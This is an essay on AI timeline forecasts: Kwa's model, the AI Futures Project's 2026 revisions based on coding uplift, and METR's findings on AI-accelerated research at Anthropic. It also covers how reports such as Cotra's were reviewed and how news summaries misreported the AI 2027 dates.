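The group also had reasons from outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also still expected AI research to be automated sooner than the group did. The group gave these predictions a little weight because, if nobody at the companies expected automation by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would happen by then.

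### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa's own model, from February 2026, has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and it doesn't use time horizons at all. Its main equation is

research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute add to research output. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so automating half the tasks is like doubling the staff, and automating 99% is like multiplying it by a hundred. Research output improves the algorithms, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better algorithms and more compute raise f.

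Kwa assumed that AI had automated between a quarter and half of AI research tasks in January 2026. At the midpoints of his ranges, reaching 99% takes about 6.3 more orders of magnitude of effective compute. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency grows 5 times a year and compute 2.6 times, so effective compute grows 13 times a year. At that steady rate, 99% automation arrives in the autumn of 2031. His simulations give a median of 2032, so the extra research from automation roughly offsets the increasing difficulty of the problems and the slower growth in compute that he expects after 2029.

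He chose mostly conservative assumptions: AI never automates quite all of the work, horizons don't grow faster than exponentially, and no AI develops superhuman research taste. The result is therefore a useful check on the AI Futures Model, because it shows that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require the assumptions the group's critics dislike most. The date is also less sensitive to the disputed rate of algorithmic progress than one might expect. If algorithms improve threefold a year instead of fivefold, the steady-rate calculation gives early 2033.

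Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. This claim seems too strong for a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up. He describes the model's inputs as educated guesses and says he can't test it on the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The weakest input is probably the speed at which gains in capability lead to automation, and it has one of the largest effects on the predicted date.

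### August: measuring uplift instead

By August the AI Futures Project largely agreed with Kwa about time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways of estimating the effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They preferred the one that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

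An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months. That puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

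The next table changes one of these inputs at a time.

| Change | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.04x | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift is now 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC needs 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The low figure of 1.04x is roughly what Kokotajlo considered a lower bound, and the high figure of 4x comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. Even these extremes give dates less than three years apart. The shape of the curve also matters much less than it did with time horizons, because only about four doublings are left. They take 18 months in total if each is 10% shorter than the last, and 25 months if each is 10% longer.

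The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The modellers extended that relationship and guessed how much a company would earn by the time it had an Automated Coder. Revenue is a less direct measure of coding ability, and they gave uplift the most weight.

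With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which he took as a reason for slightly more confidence. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results. But he chose all of them after years of forecasting the same event, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate forecasters. The group acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs.

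### What the authors add by judgement

Each author then adjusts the model's output to get an "all-things-considered" forecast, which is the probability they actually believe. For the Automated Coder, the August forecasts were:

| Author | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
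| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The 10% dates are at most five months apart, but the 90% dates differ by four decades. Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier, because events had been following *AI 2027* at about three quarters of its pace. Lifland moved his later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for shortages of training data. He had made the same adjustment for *AI 2027* and thought it had turned out well. Brendan Halstead's model runs gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he cut to 60% because he found the model too confident.

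The August update also specified that the forecasts would from then on assume development went as fast as is technically feasible. The group's earlier documentation had implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, although some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. Comparisons with the earlier dates are therefore slightly uncertain.

### How good the evidence on uplift is

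Experiments are the best way to measure uplift, but they have become hard to run. In early 2025 METR randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task, and found that AI made the work take 19% longer. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the average time by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new ones, though both results were compatible with no effect.

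These figures are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the experiment missed work on which AI helps most. METR now considers the results very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

Surveys, by contrast, can overstate how much AI speeds up work. In the early 2025 experiment, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. In a May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

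Kokotajlo's doubling time nevertheless relies partly on such surveys. Anthropic's staff reported that their coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.5 months after allowing for an unusually capable model at the end of that period. They argue that exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time unless it gets worse. The exaggeration may well have got worse, but even if the 1.25x was accurate and the true figure at the end was only 2x, uplift minus one still doubled twice in seven months. Surveys therefore seem more useful for estimating the trend in uplift than its level.

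A third source is the amount of code people produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, Kwa estimated how much the extra code might increase research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives an increase in total output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI also writes almost twice as many lines for the same job, the factor falls to about 2. His central estimate was 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

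AI research needs compute as well as labour, so making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up AI progress by less than 2.5 times. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, a 2.5x uplift for researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's August figure of 2x, which covers only coding, gives about 1.2 times under the same assumptions. In November, METR's findings pointed to the higher number.

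### November: METR's report from inside Anthropic

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, until late October. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, and could interview about 15 employees. METR's finding that the pace doubled applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

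That result depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analytical choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index also mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, where AI has been improving fastest. METR adds that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look like acceleration. METR also gives reasons its estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

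METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It was much less confident in attributing perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taking 80% of the increase in the index gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses as the speed-up due to AI. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.6 at the top. The bottom figure would not be surprising, because Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

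Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported a few months earlier. By Greenblatt's formula, a true 12-fold gain would make progress almost four times as fast, which is above METR's range. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

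METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, also found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

### From a 1.7x speed-up to 2027

Lifland and colleagues published their revision five days after METR's report. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, the earliest forecast in the group, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

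They tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
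| Extend self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The first method gives the earliest date because the surviving runs usually start with better research taste and include the effect of further automation. Requiring these runs to match a 1.2x speed-up in May as well makes the dates later, because most of them had been growing faster than that. The methods are less independent than they look, because several use figures from the same company.

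Filtering the runs also assumes that the model is right and that something unlikely under it has happened. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the model had given a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November a probability of less than 4%. A result that unlikely can also mean that the measurement is wrong. If METR were ten times as likely to arrive at such an estimate when the true speed-up was at least 1.7x as when it was lower, a 4% probability would rise to only about 29%.

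The 4% was probably too low, which would justify a bigger change. Kwa's July estimate already implied a speed-up of about 1.7x, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had reported at least 1.5x six weeks before METR's report. The authors accept that their model went wrong, but their preliminary analysis did not establish why. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Until they know what was wrong with the model, the February date deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations, which mostly point to the second half of 2027.

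### Replies to the November forecast

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He also noted that with exponential growth, a small change in acceleration can move the date a lot. Still, he would be surprised if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028, if nobody slows down.

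*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is more sceptical. Its evidence from OpenAI shows that the length of real research tasks AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart would suggest. This is a serious objection to methods that assume benchmark gains carry over to research. But the essay makes little use of data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, so it doesn't directly contradict METR's finding about that company.

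A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thought METR's report was "missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

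## How drafts are released, reviewed and revised

Timeline reports rarely go through a journal, so their authors decide when to release them. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast before they knew what was wrong with their model. Cotra also released her report early, but she tried to control how people shared it.

### Cotra's terms of release

In September 2020 Cotra put her report in a public Google Drive folder and announced it in a short forum post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, asking for feedback. The report came with a quantitative model in Python. The research organisation Ought had helped her connect the model to its forecasting platform, Elicit, so readers could see other people's forecasts for various inputs. Readers who disagreed with her date could therefore look for the input behind the disagreement.

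She asked readers not to share the report widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting only its key graphs on Facebook or Twitter. She had worked mostly on the structure of the framework, and many of the inputs were not yet settled. She had written most of the text before July and had not fully incorporated the feedback she had received since. The report might contain errors, and its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

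The request was sensible, because a graph that crosses 50% around 2050 shows none of those warnings. But anyone could open the folder, and her terms allowed longer summaries. Within a month, Rohin Shah featured the report in the Alignment Newsletter, which he had created. A copy of her post went up on the Effective Altruism Forum in December, with her permission, and drew no comments. In August 2021 Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, published his summary for lay readers. By then the draft had become a standard reference, though she still considered its numbers unsettled.

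### Review without a journal

A timeline report's authors usually choose their own reviewers. They can also publish without answering the reviewers' comments, because nobody has a journal editor's power to refuse publication until they do.

Open Philanthropy often asked many people to review its reports. Davidson's 2021 report on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth links to reviews by economists, including his exchanges with the sceptical ones. His *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his 2023 study, thanks 27 people for feedback in its acknowledgements. They include Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, so he also asked people who were unlikely to agree with him.

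Invited reviewers don't necessarily read everything. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a form about the same study, one reviewer reported closely reading the abstract, two summaries, two technical sections and a separate mathematical description. They had also tried the interactive model and skimmed the rest. Greenblatt spent about three hours on Epoch's GATE model and skipped or skimmed some sections, but still identified a strength, its treatment of how AI revenue pays for more chip factories. Reviewers who read this way can find a missing factor or a weak argument, but they are unlikely to find a wrong number in a spreadsheet. Both reviewers helpfully stated how much they had read, which readers of a journal article seldom learn about its referees.

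Two reviews of the anchors report appeared in late 2022. One was by David Roodman, whose model of economic growth others had already used to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, and the other was an external review by Jennifer Lin. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 that August, so both reviews came too late to shape the forecast that most people cite.

Forum readers had been commenting since 2020, but they mostly criticised the weights on the anchors, while Cotra's largest error up to 2025 was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Anyone could have an opinion without data on whether building AI will take as much computing as evolution did, but checking how quickly algorithms improve required data, and there was little of it in 2020.

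Some readers examined the models themselves. One, commenting on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, had spent a few months reading and thinking about Cotra's report. They changed the settings in her spreadsheet to values they found more plausible and worked out which changes explained most of the difference between their dates and hers. titotal examined the code behind *AI 2027* with similar care and found an unused curve. Invited reviewers who work mainly from summaries would probably have missed it, but titotal's critique came out two months after the scenario.

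Forum review also depends on who happens to notice a post. Crox had his *Takeoff speeds update* reviewed before publishing it, but one reader was puzzled to find no discussion of it. The update had received about a tenth as many upvotes as a recent fictional story about an AI takeover.

Funders have also offered prizes for criticism. The Future Fund announced an AI Worldview Prize in September 2022, and Open Philanthropy announced the winners of its own contest a year later. A prize can pay for months of work that nobody would put into a forum comment, but the judges are often the people whose views are in question. Yudkowsky later complained that Open Philanthropy had given all its prize money to entries that argued for later dates or lower risk, when he thought it had erred in the other direction. Because judges reward the arguments they find persuasive at the time, a contest may not reveal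 a mistake they share with the entrants.

### Whose view was the anchors report?

In December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, an account of Open Philanthropy's history that he had been giving in private, and invited people to refute it. He believed that Cotra's median, 30 years away, had been the organisation's effective position, that this position had controlled its funding, and that Open Philanthropy had promoted it at the expense of saner views. He recalled its staff telling him in person that Cotra's report was representative, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly that outlook.

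He said he would change his mind if someone showed that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people who expected AI sooner had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count forum posts by mid-level staff as evidence.

Shah, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, accepted part of this in the LessWrong thread. He said that if he had to ascribe a belief to Open Philanthropy in about 2020, it would be a median of roughly 30 years. But he added that only the anchors report had that median. Davidson's semi-informative priors gave much later dates, and his compute-centric model gave earlier ones. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* fitted curves to Cotra's anchors report and Davidson's priors report, and got an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100 from the first and 18% from the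 second. That gap exaggerates the disagreement, because Davidson had deliberately left out most of what people know about AI, but an organisation could still hardly have adopted both forecasts.

In a 2024 list of its staff's writings on AI, Open Philanthropy stated that it had no institutional view and that its staff often disagreed. But a funder with no official position can still make most of its decisions from one outlook.

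The evidence about grants is more helpful, and most of it goes against Yudkowsky. Another participant in the thread cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Karnofsky wrote that he would not have given AI risk such a high priority without this belief. Many of the staff also thought their money could do the most good if transformative AI arrived early, so they could aim grants at that case whatever their median estimate was.

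Cotra said in the 2021 AXRP interview that Open Philanthropy would have put more into slow investments, such as working with high school students and teaching careful reasoning to a broad public, if it had found no plausible case for transformative AI within 30 years. It would also have made fewer AI-specific requests. Its actual strategy was based on the chance of an early arrival.

The median did matter, though. In *AMA*, a February 2021 question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotra (2021) agreed that a date of 2032 instead of 2050 would change the organisation's priorities. She added that it was running internal projects that might convince it of much shorter timelines. If 2032 would have changed the priorities, believing 2050 must have affected them too. Yudkowsky therefore seems right that the report influenced funding, but wrong that a 30-year median controlled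 it.

Davidson's compute-centric report came out two months after ChatGPT, which also made its timing look suspicious. Shah rejected the idea that Open Philanthropy had held the report back until short timelines became respectable. The organisation's reports usually took more than a year, including a long final stage of expert review, and a large funder could hardly have changed its policy and polished a report in two months. A spreadsheet version of Davidson's model already existed in December 2021.

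Yudkowsky had also blamed effective altruists in Oxford. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord replied with the results of a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which participants drew their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079, giving a group median of 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did.

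These shorter timelines got much less publicity than the 2050 estimate. One participant in the LessWrong thread remembered a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded secrecy, because they feared other people would conclude AI was important without seeing that it was dangerous. If this is accurate, it supports Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity but weakens his complaint about beliefs.

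He also applied his test for evidence unevenly. He ruled out forum posts by staff as signs of dissent, but a staff member had released the anchors report itself through a forum post with a disclaimer. His test would presumably also exclude Cotra's move to 2040, which was published before ChatGPT. In his favour, Open Philanthropy's own leader summarised the 2020 report for the public, and the 2024 list includes it without calling it a draft, so readers had good reason to give the report more authority than Cotra's disclaimer did.

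Owen Cotton-Barratt was broadly sympathetic to the reports and saw them as honest attempts to work things out in public, though he granted that their source, a big funder, complicated matters. Yudkowsky replied that the staff were earnest but had not taken seriously how hard it is to keep beliefs free of what funders and friends want to hear. Shah's experience suggests that some of them did take a related problem seriously. When he once asked an Open Philanthropy employee for their opinion, they refused in case grantees adapted their own views to match.

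Yudkowsky said he would probably not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled the estimate as obviously wrong but possibly worth building on. A funder is unlikely to publish research under that label. Open Philanthropy could more realistically have printed the medians of several staff members and advisers beside Cotra's. According to one commenter, her footnotes mentioned respected advisers with shorter timelines, but few people who quote a date read the footnotes.

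### Regular updates and editable models

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project publish separate forecasts under their own names and list what each of them added to the model's output by judgement. Visitors to the project's website can change the model's inputs and see how the forecast dates change. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers do the same with Davidson's model, and Epoch AI invites them to report problems with the code.

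The group also intends to revise its forecasts regularly, and it plots its authors' earlier median forecasts, going back to 2021. Other projects and the work of documenting changes delayed its update for the second quarter of 2026 until August. Cotra's 2022 revision, by comparison, was a single post.

Regular revision gives authors a reason to recheck old shortcuts. Until August, the group calibrated its model as if AI were not yet speeding up research. Suppose a capability score rises 15 points a year while effective compute grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude, 0.1 of which comes from AI's help. If the modellers leave out that help, they calculate that each order of magnitude adds 15 points, when it actually adds 13.6. A target 30 points away then seems to need 2 orders of magnitude instead of 2.2, so at the actual rate of growth the forecast date is about two months too early. The shortcut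 caused little error while AI contributed almost nothing, but the error would have grown as AI contributed more.

The August decision to assume no deliberate slowdown also came from rechecking. The authors admitted they had been unclear about this and had not thought much about it. They considered the new assumption more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

Allowing for a slowdown can change a probability a lot. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 50% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by November 2027. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that governments or companies slow development enough to prevent that would lower the figure to 40%. The AI Futures Project edited its documentation to match the new rule, but readers can't tell from those edits which of its earlier medians allowed for a slowdown.

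### Releasing early or waiting

Davidson spent the year after the first spreadsheet of his compute-centric report adding features, answering feedback and testing how far the results depended on his assumptions. After this review, the report still used Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress, and the study behind the usual threefold figure did not appear until 2024. Meanwhile, people outside his circle of reviewers had to work without a model of how AI might speed up its own development. When only new data can reveal an error, releasing a draft early does little harm and lets more people start work.

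A careful outsider can find mistakes in code and unclear definitions before publication. This check matters more when the first audience is large. Cotra showed her draft to forum readers who were used to provisional work, while *AI 2027* was released to a wide public as a finished scenario. It would have benefited from a reader like titotal before its launch.

A long review is also less practical when the forecast event is close. Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and if they had waited as long as Davidson did, their forecast would have come out at the end of that year. Even so, they published very quickly, within five days of METR's report, and a few weeks of outside checking would have done little harm.

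## How public summaries change what a report says

Cotra asked readers not to share her report as a few key graphs, but most people learn about a timeline report from a summary. Summaries often have room for only one date, while a forecast that spreads over decades can yield several kinds of date, all correct. A summary can mislead when its writer doesn't know which kind they have, or compares it with a date of another kind.

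### Three dates from one forecast

The forecast in this table is an invented example. It gives a 48% chance that an unspecified AI event will happen after 2030.

| Year | Chance that it happens that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 15% | 19% |
| 2028 | 13% | 32% |
| 2029 | 11% | 43% |
| 2030 | 9% | 52% |

The forecast's mode, the single year with the highest probability, is 2027. The median is 2030, because the cumulative probability passes 50% late in that year. Both figures are accurate, but 2027 alone is a poor summary, since the forecaster sees an 81% chance that the event comes after 2027. Many AI forecasts are skewed this way. An event can't arrive before today but could be decades away, so the median tends to fall after the mode.

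If the forecaster mentions the modal year to a reporter in spring and the median in winter, the reporter could write that the forecast has moved three years later, although no number in the table has changed.

Modellers often also publish the date they get by running the model once with every input set to its median. The AI Futures Project warns that this can differ significantly from the median of many simulated runs. In a second invented example, a project finishes once its chips and its training data are both ready, and each is equally likely to be ready in 2028, 2030 or 2032, independently of the other. A single run with both inputs at their medians gives 2030. But the chance that both are ready by 2030 is only 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%, so the median of the simulated dates is 2032. If the project needed only one of the two, the median would be 2028, and the single run would still give 2030.

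### The anchors report under five dates

At least five different dates have circulated for Cotra's 2020 model. The last column gives the model's probability that transformative AI arrives by each date. The figures for dates after 2052 are estimated from the slope of the model's curve.

| Date | Where it appears | Model's probability by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | Cotra's rounded median | 47% |
| 2052 | The model's median, in the summary by Epoch AI | 50% |
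| 2053 | Astral Codex Ten, in a comparison with Davidson's model | Just over 50% |
| About 2055 | The lay summary by Karnofsky | About 52% |
| "The 2050s" | Astral Codex Ten | 47% to about 55% |

The dates from 2050 to 2055 differ only by rounding. The curve is so flat there that moving the date by five years changes the probability by about five percentage points, and no sensible plan would depend on which of these dates someone had read.

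In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a timeline "centered around the 2050s". This is also a fair rounding, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Cotra expected AI in that decade. Her model gives only about an 8% chance of that, compared with 30% for the years from 2037 to 2050. One reader of her chart picked out 2038 to 2045 as the likeliest years, with a little over 2% each, which puts them about a decade before the model's median.

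The same reader compared the median with a life expectancy. In 1990, the median estimate was that a 52-year-old American woman would live until about 2020, but nobody would have told her she would die in 2020.

The summaries also describe the forecast differently, in ways that change its meaning. The report's chart shows the probability that somebody can afford the training run. Alexander calls the forecast an AGI timeline, and Karnofsky told readers they could roughly treat the chart as the probability that transformative AI had been developed. Karnofsky added that the report has more nuance on this, but a reader who saw only the chart would miss the step between affording the training run and developing the AI, which could take years.

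His summary also gives the chance by 2036 as "more than 10%", while the model has 17% and Cotra's own figure was about 15%. His wording is accurate, but a reader who remembers it as "10% by 2036" loses at least a third of the probability in the period that mattered most to Open Philanthropy, which is more serious than the difference between 2050 and 2055.

A summary can also repeat a forecast that the forecaster has since revised. Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, so anyone who quoted 2050 as her view after that was off by ten years.

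### How medians exaggerate disagreement

Medians can make two forecasters look much further apart than they are. Suppose a reader accepts Cotra's model but multiplies every probability by 0.9 to allow for obstacles the model leaves out. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 falls from 17% to 15%, and the chance by 2100 falls from 78% to 70%. But the median moves about eight years, from 2052 to around 2060, because the adjusted probability reaches 50% only when the original reaches about 56%.

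In the forum debate over Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra's report, a friend of Cotra's argued that people's timelines look more extreme when others summarise them by the median instead of by the probability for a particular year. Cotra gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and the friend guessed that some of the people who expected it much sooner might have said 40%. That gap is large, but either probability would be a good reason to prepare for transformative AI by 2036. A reader who saw only the medians would probably think that only the people with the shorter timelines had reason to prepare.

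By June 2025, Lifland had revised the models behind *AI 2027*, and their median dates for the arrival of a superhuman coder had moved to 2029 and 2030. The models still gave a chance of roughly 25% to 40% that one would arrive by the end of 2027. A headline that reported only the new medians would have hidden that the original date was still a serious possibility.

A probability for a single year can hide disagreement in the same way. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasters, for example, nearly agreed on the early dates but not on the late ones. A summary can avoid both problems by giving two or three points on the curve.

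### The "delay" of January 2026

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project released its new model, and within weeks several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo and his team had pushed back the forecast they made in *AI 2027*. The Guardian's story also ran in the Irish Examiner, under the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". It opened with an expert who had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Further down, the reporter explained that 2027 was the team's "most likely" guess for when AI would code fully autonomously, and that some members had longer timelines. The new forecast put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

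The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* also contrasted 2027 with the 2030s and 2034, and reported a delay of about three years. It quoted a post on X in which Kokotajlo gave his own date as "around 2030", and presented the post as his explanation of the new model. But according to the AI Futures Project, he wrote the post in November, before the model came out.

Both papers also quoted Kokotajlo's statement in that post that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published. This contradicts the story that he predicted 2027 and then changed his mind, but neither article discusses the contradiction.

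Inc. went much further, reporting in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In *AI 2027*, AI kills everyone in only one of the two endings, in 2030. The two newspapers got this right, but both remarked that the new forecast has no date for the end of humanity, which makes it sound as though the forecasters had withdrawn one. The 2030 date came from one ending of a story, and the new model only estimates when AI will reach certain abilities.

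The authors published a correction that month. The AI Futures Project also lists The Washington Post, which ran the headline "The world has a few more years", and the Daily Mirror, whose headline offered to reveal "exactly how long is left". The authors found three kinds of error:

- Some articles implied that the authors had been confident that an AI milestone would arrive in 2027.
- Most compared the old modal year with a date from the new model, run with every input at its median. The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median.
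- Most treated the dates shown on the project's website as Kokotajlo's, although the website had calculated them from Lifland's inputs.

The articles support some of these complaints better than others. The charge of implied certainty is plainly right about Inc. but less fair to the Guardian, whose reporter included the "most likely" and the longer timelines, though well below a headline and an opening that suggest a firm prediction. Both newspapers compare an old mode with a new median-input date. The mix-up between the two forecasters is harder to find in them, because both attribute 2034 to the group's forecast or its model. Readers would probably have taken it for Kokotajlo's date anyway, since he is the only member of the group that either paper names.

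A comparison of like with like shows how much the forecasts had really moved:

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Modal year against the website's date for the Automated Coder | 2027 | May 2031 | About 4 years |
| Modal year against the website's date for superintelligence | 2027 | July 2034 | About 7 years |

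The reporters were right that both men had moved to later dates. The Independent's figure of about three years for the delay is close to the true one, although the same article gives the dates 2027 and 2034, which are seven years apart. The change also looks less dramatic alongside Kokotajlo's earlier estimates. His median was about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 by the end of 2022, so in January 2026 he was roughly back where he had been five years before.

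The website's dates in the table come from a Japanese trade article by 一色, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034?"). The article is more careful than most about uncertainty, and explains that the dates are representative values from a probability model and that nothing is bound to happen in a particular month. But it still compares the new date for the Automated Coder with the old 2027 date and reports a delay of about four years, and its title refers to an AI that can write software as AGI. The warning about uncertainty doesn't make the comparison valid if the two dates measure different things.

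The error kept spreading after the correction. In October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. His median had actually moved from 2028 to December 2030, and 2034 was the website's date for superintelligence with Lifland's inputs. The article was also out of date. In April, the AI Futures Project had brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward by more than a year, and by August he had brought it forward again, to November 2027.

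### The authors' share of the blame

The title *AI 2027* caused much of the distortion, because the year is the only detail it gives about the forecast. Kokotajlo later wrote in a forum thread that the authors had held a survey to choose it. His own first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", named after his 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like", but discussions with others convinced him that the title should be short and include the year. In hindsight, he thought only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. Another participant defended the published title, arguing that the alternatives would have attracted less attention.

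The launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, did disclose that 2027 wasn't the team's median. Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gave his post the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and explained that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 during the project, while other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning there is roughly a one in five chance of things moving at least that quickly.

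Readers who opened only the scenario had a harder time telling that 2027 was not the median forecast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe the scenario as their "best guess" and as one of many possible futures. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a plain statement that 2027 was the mode and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Reporters could have seen this statement before the January stories. But Kokotajlo had publicly given 2027 as his *median* as late as January 2025, and a journalist who had followed him for years might reasonably have thought it still was.

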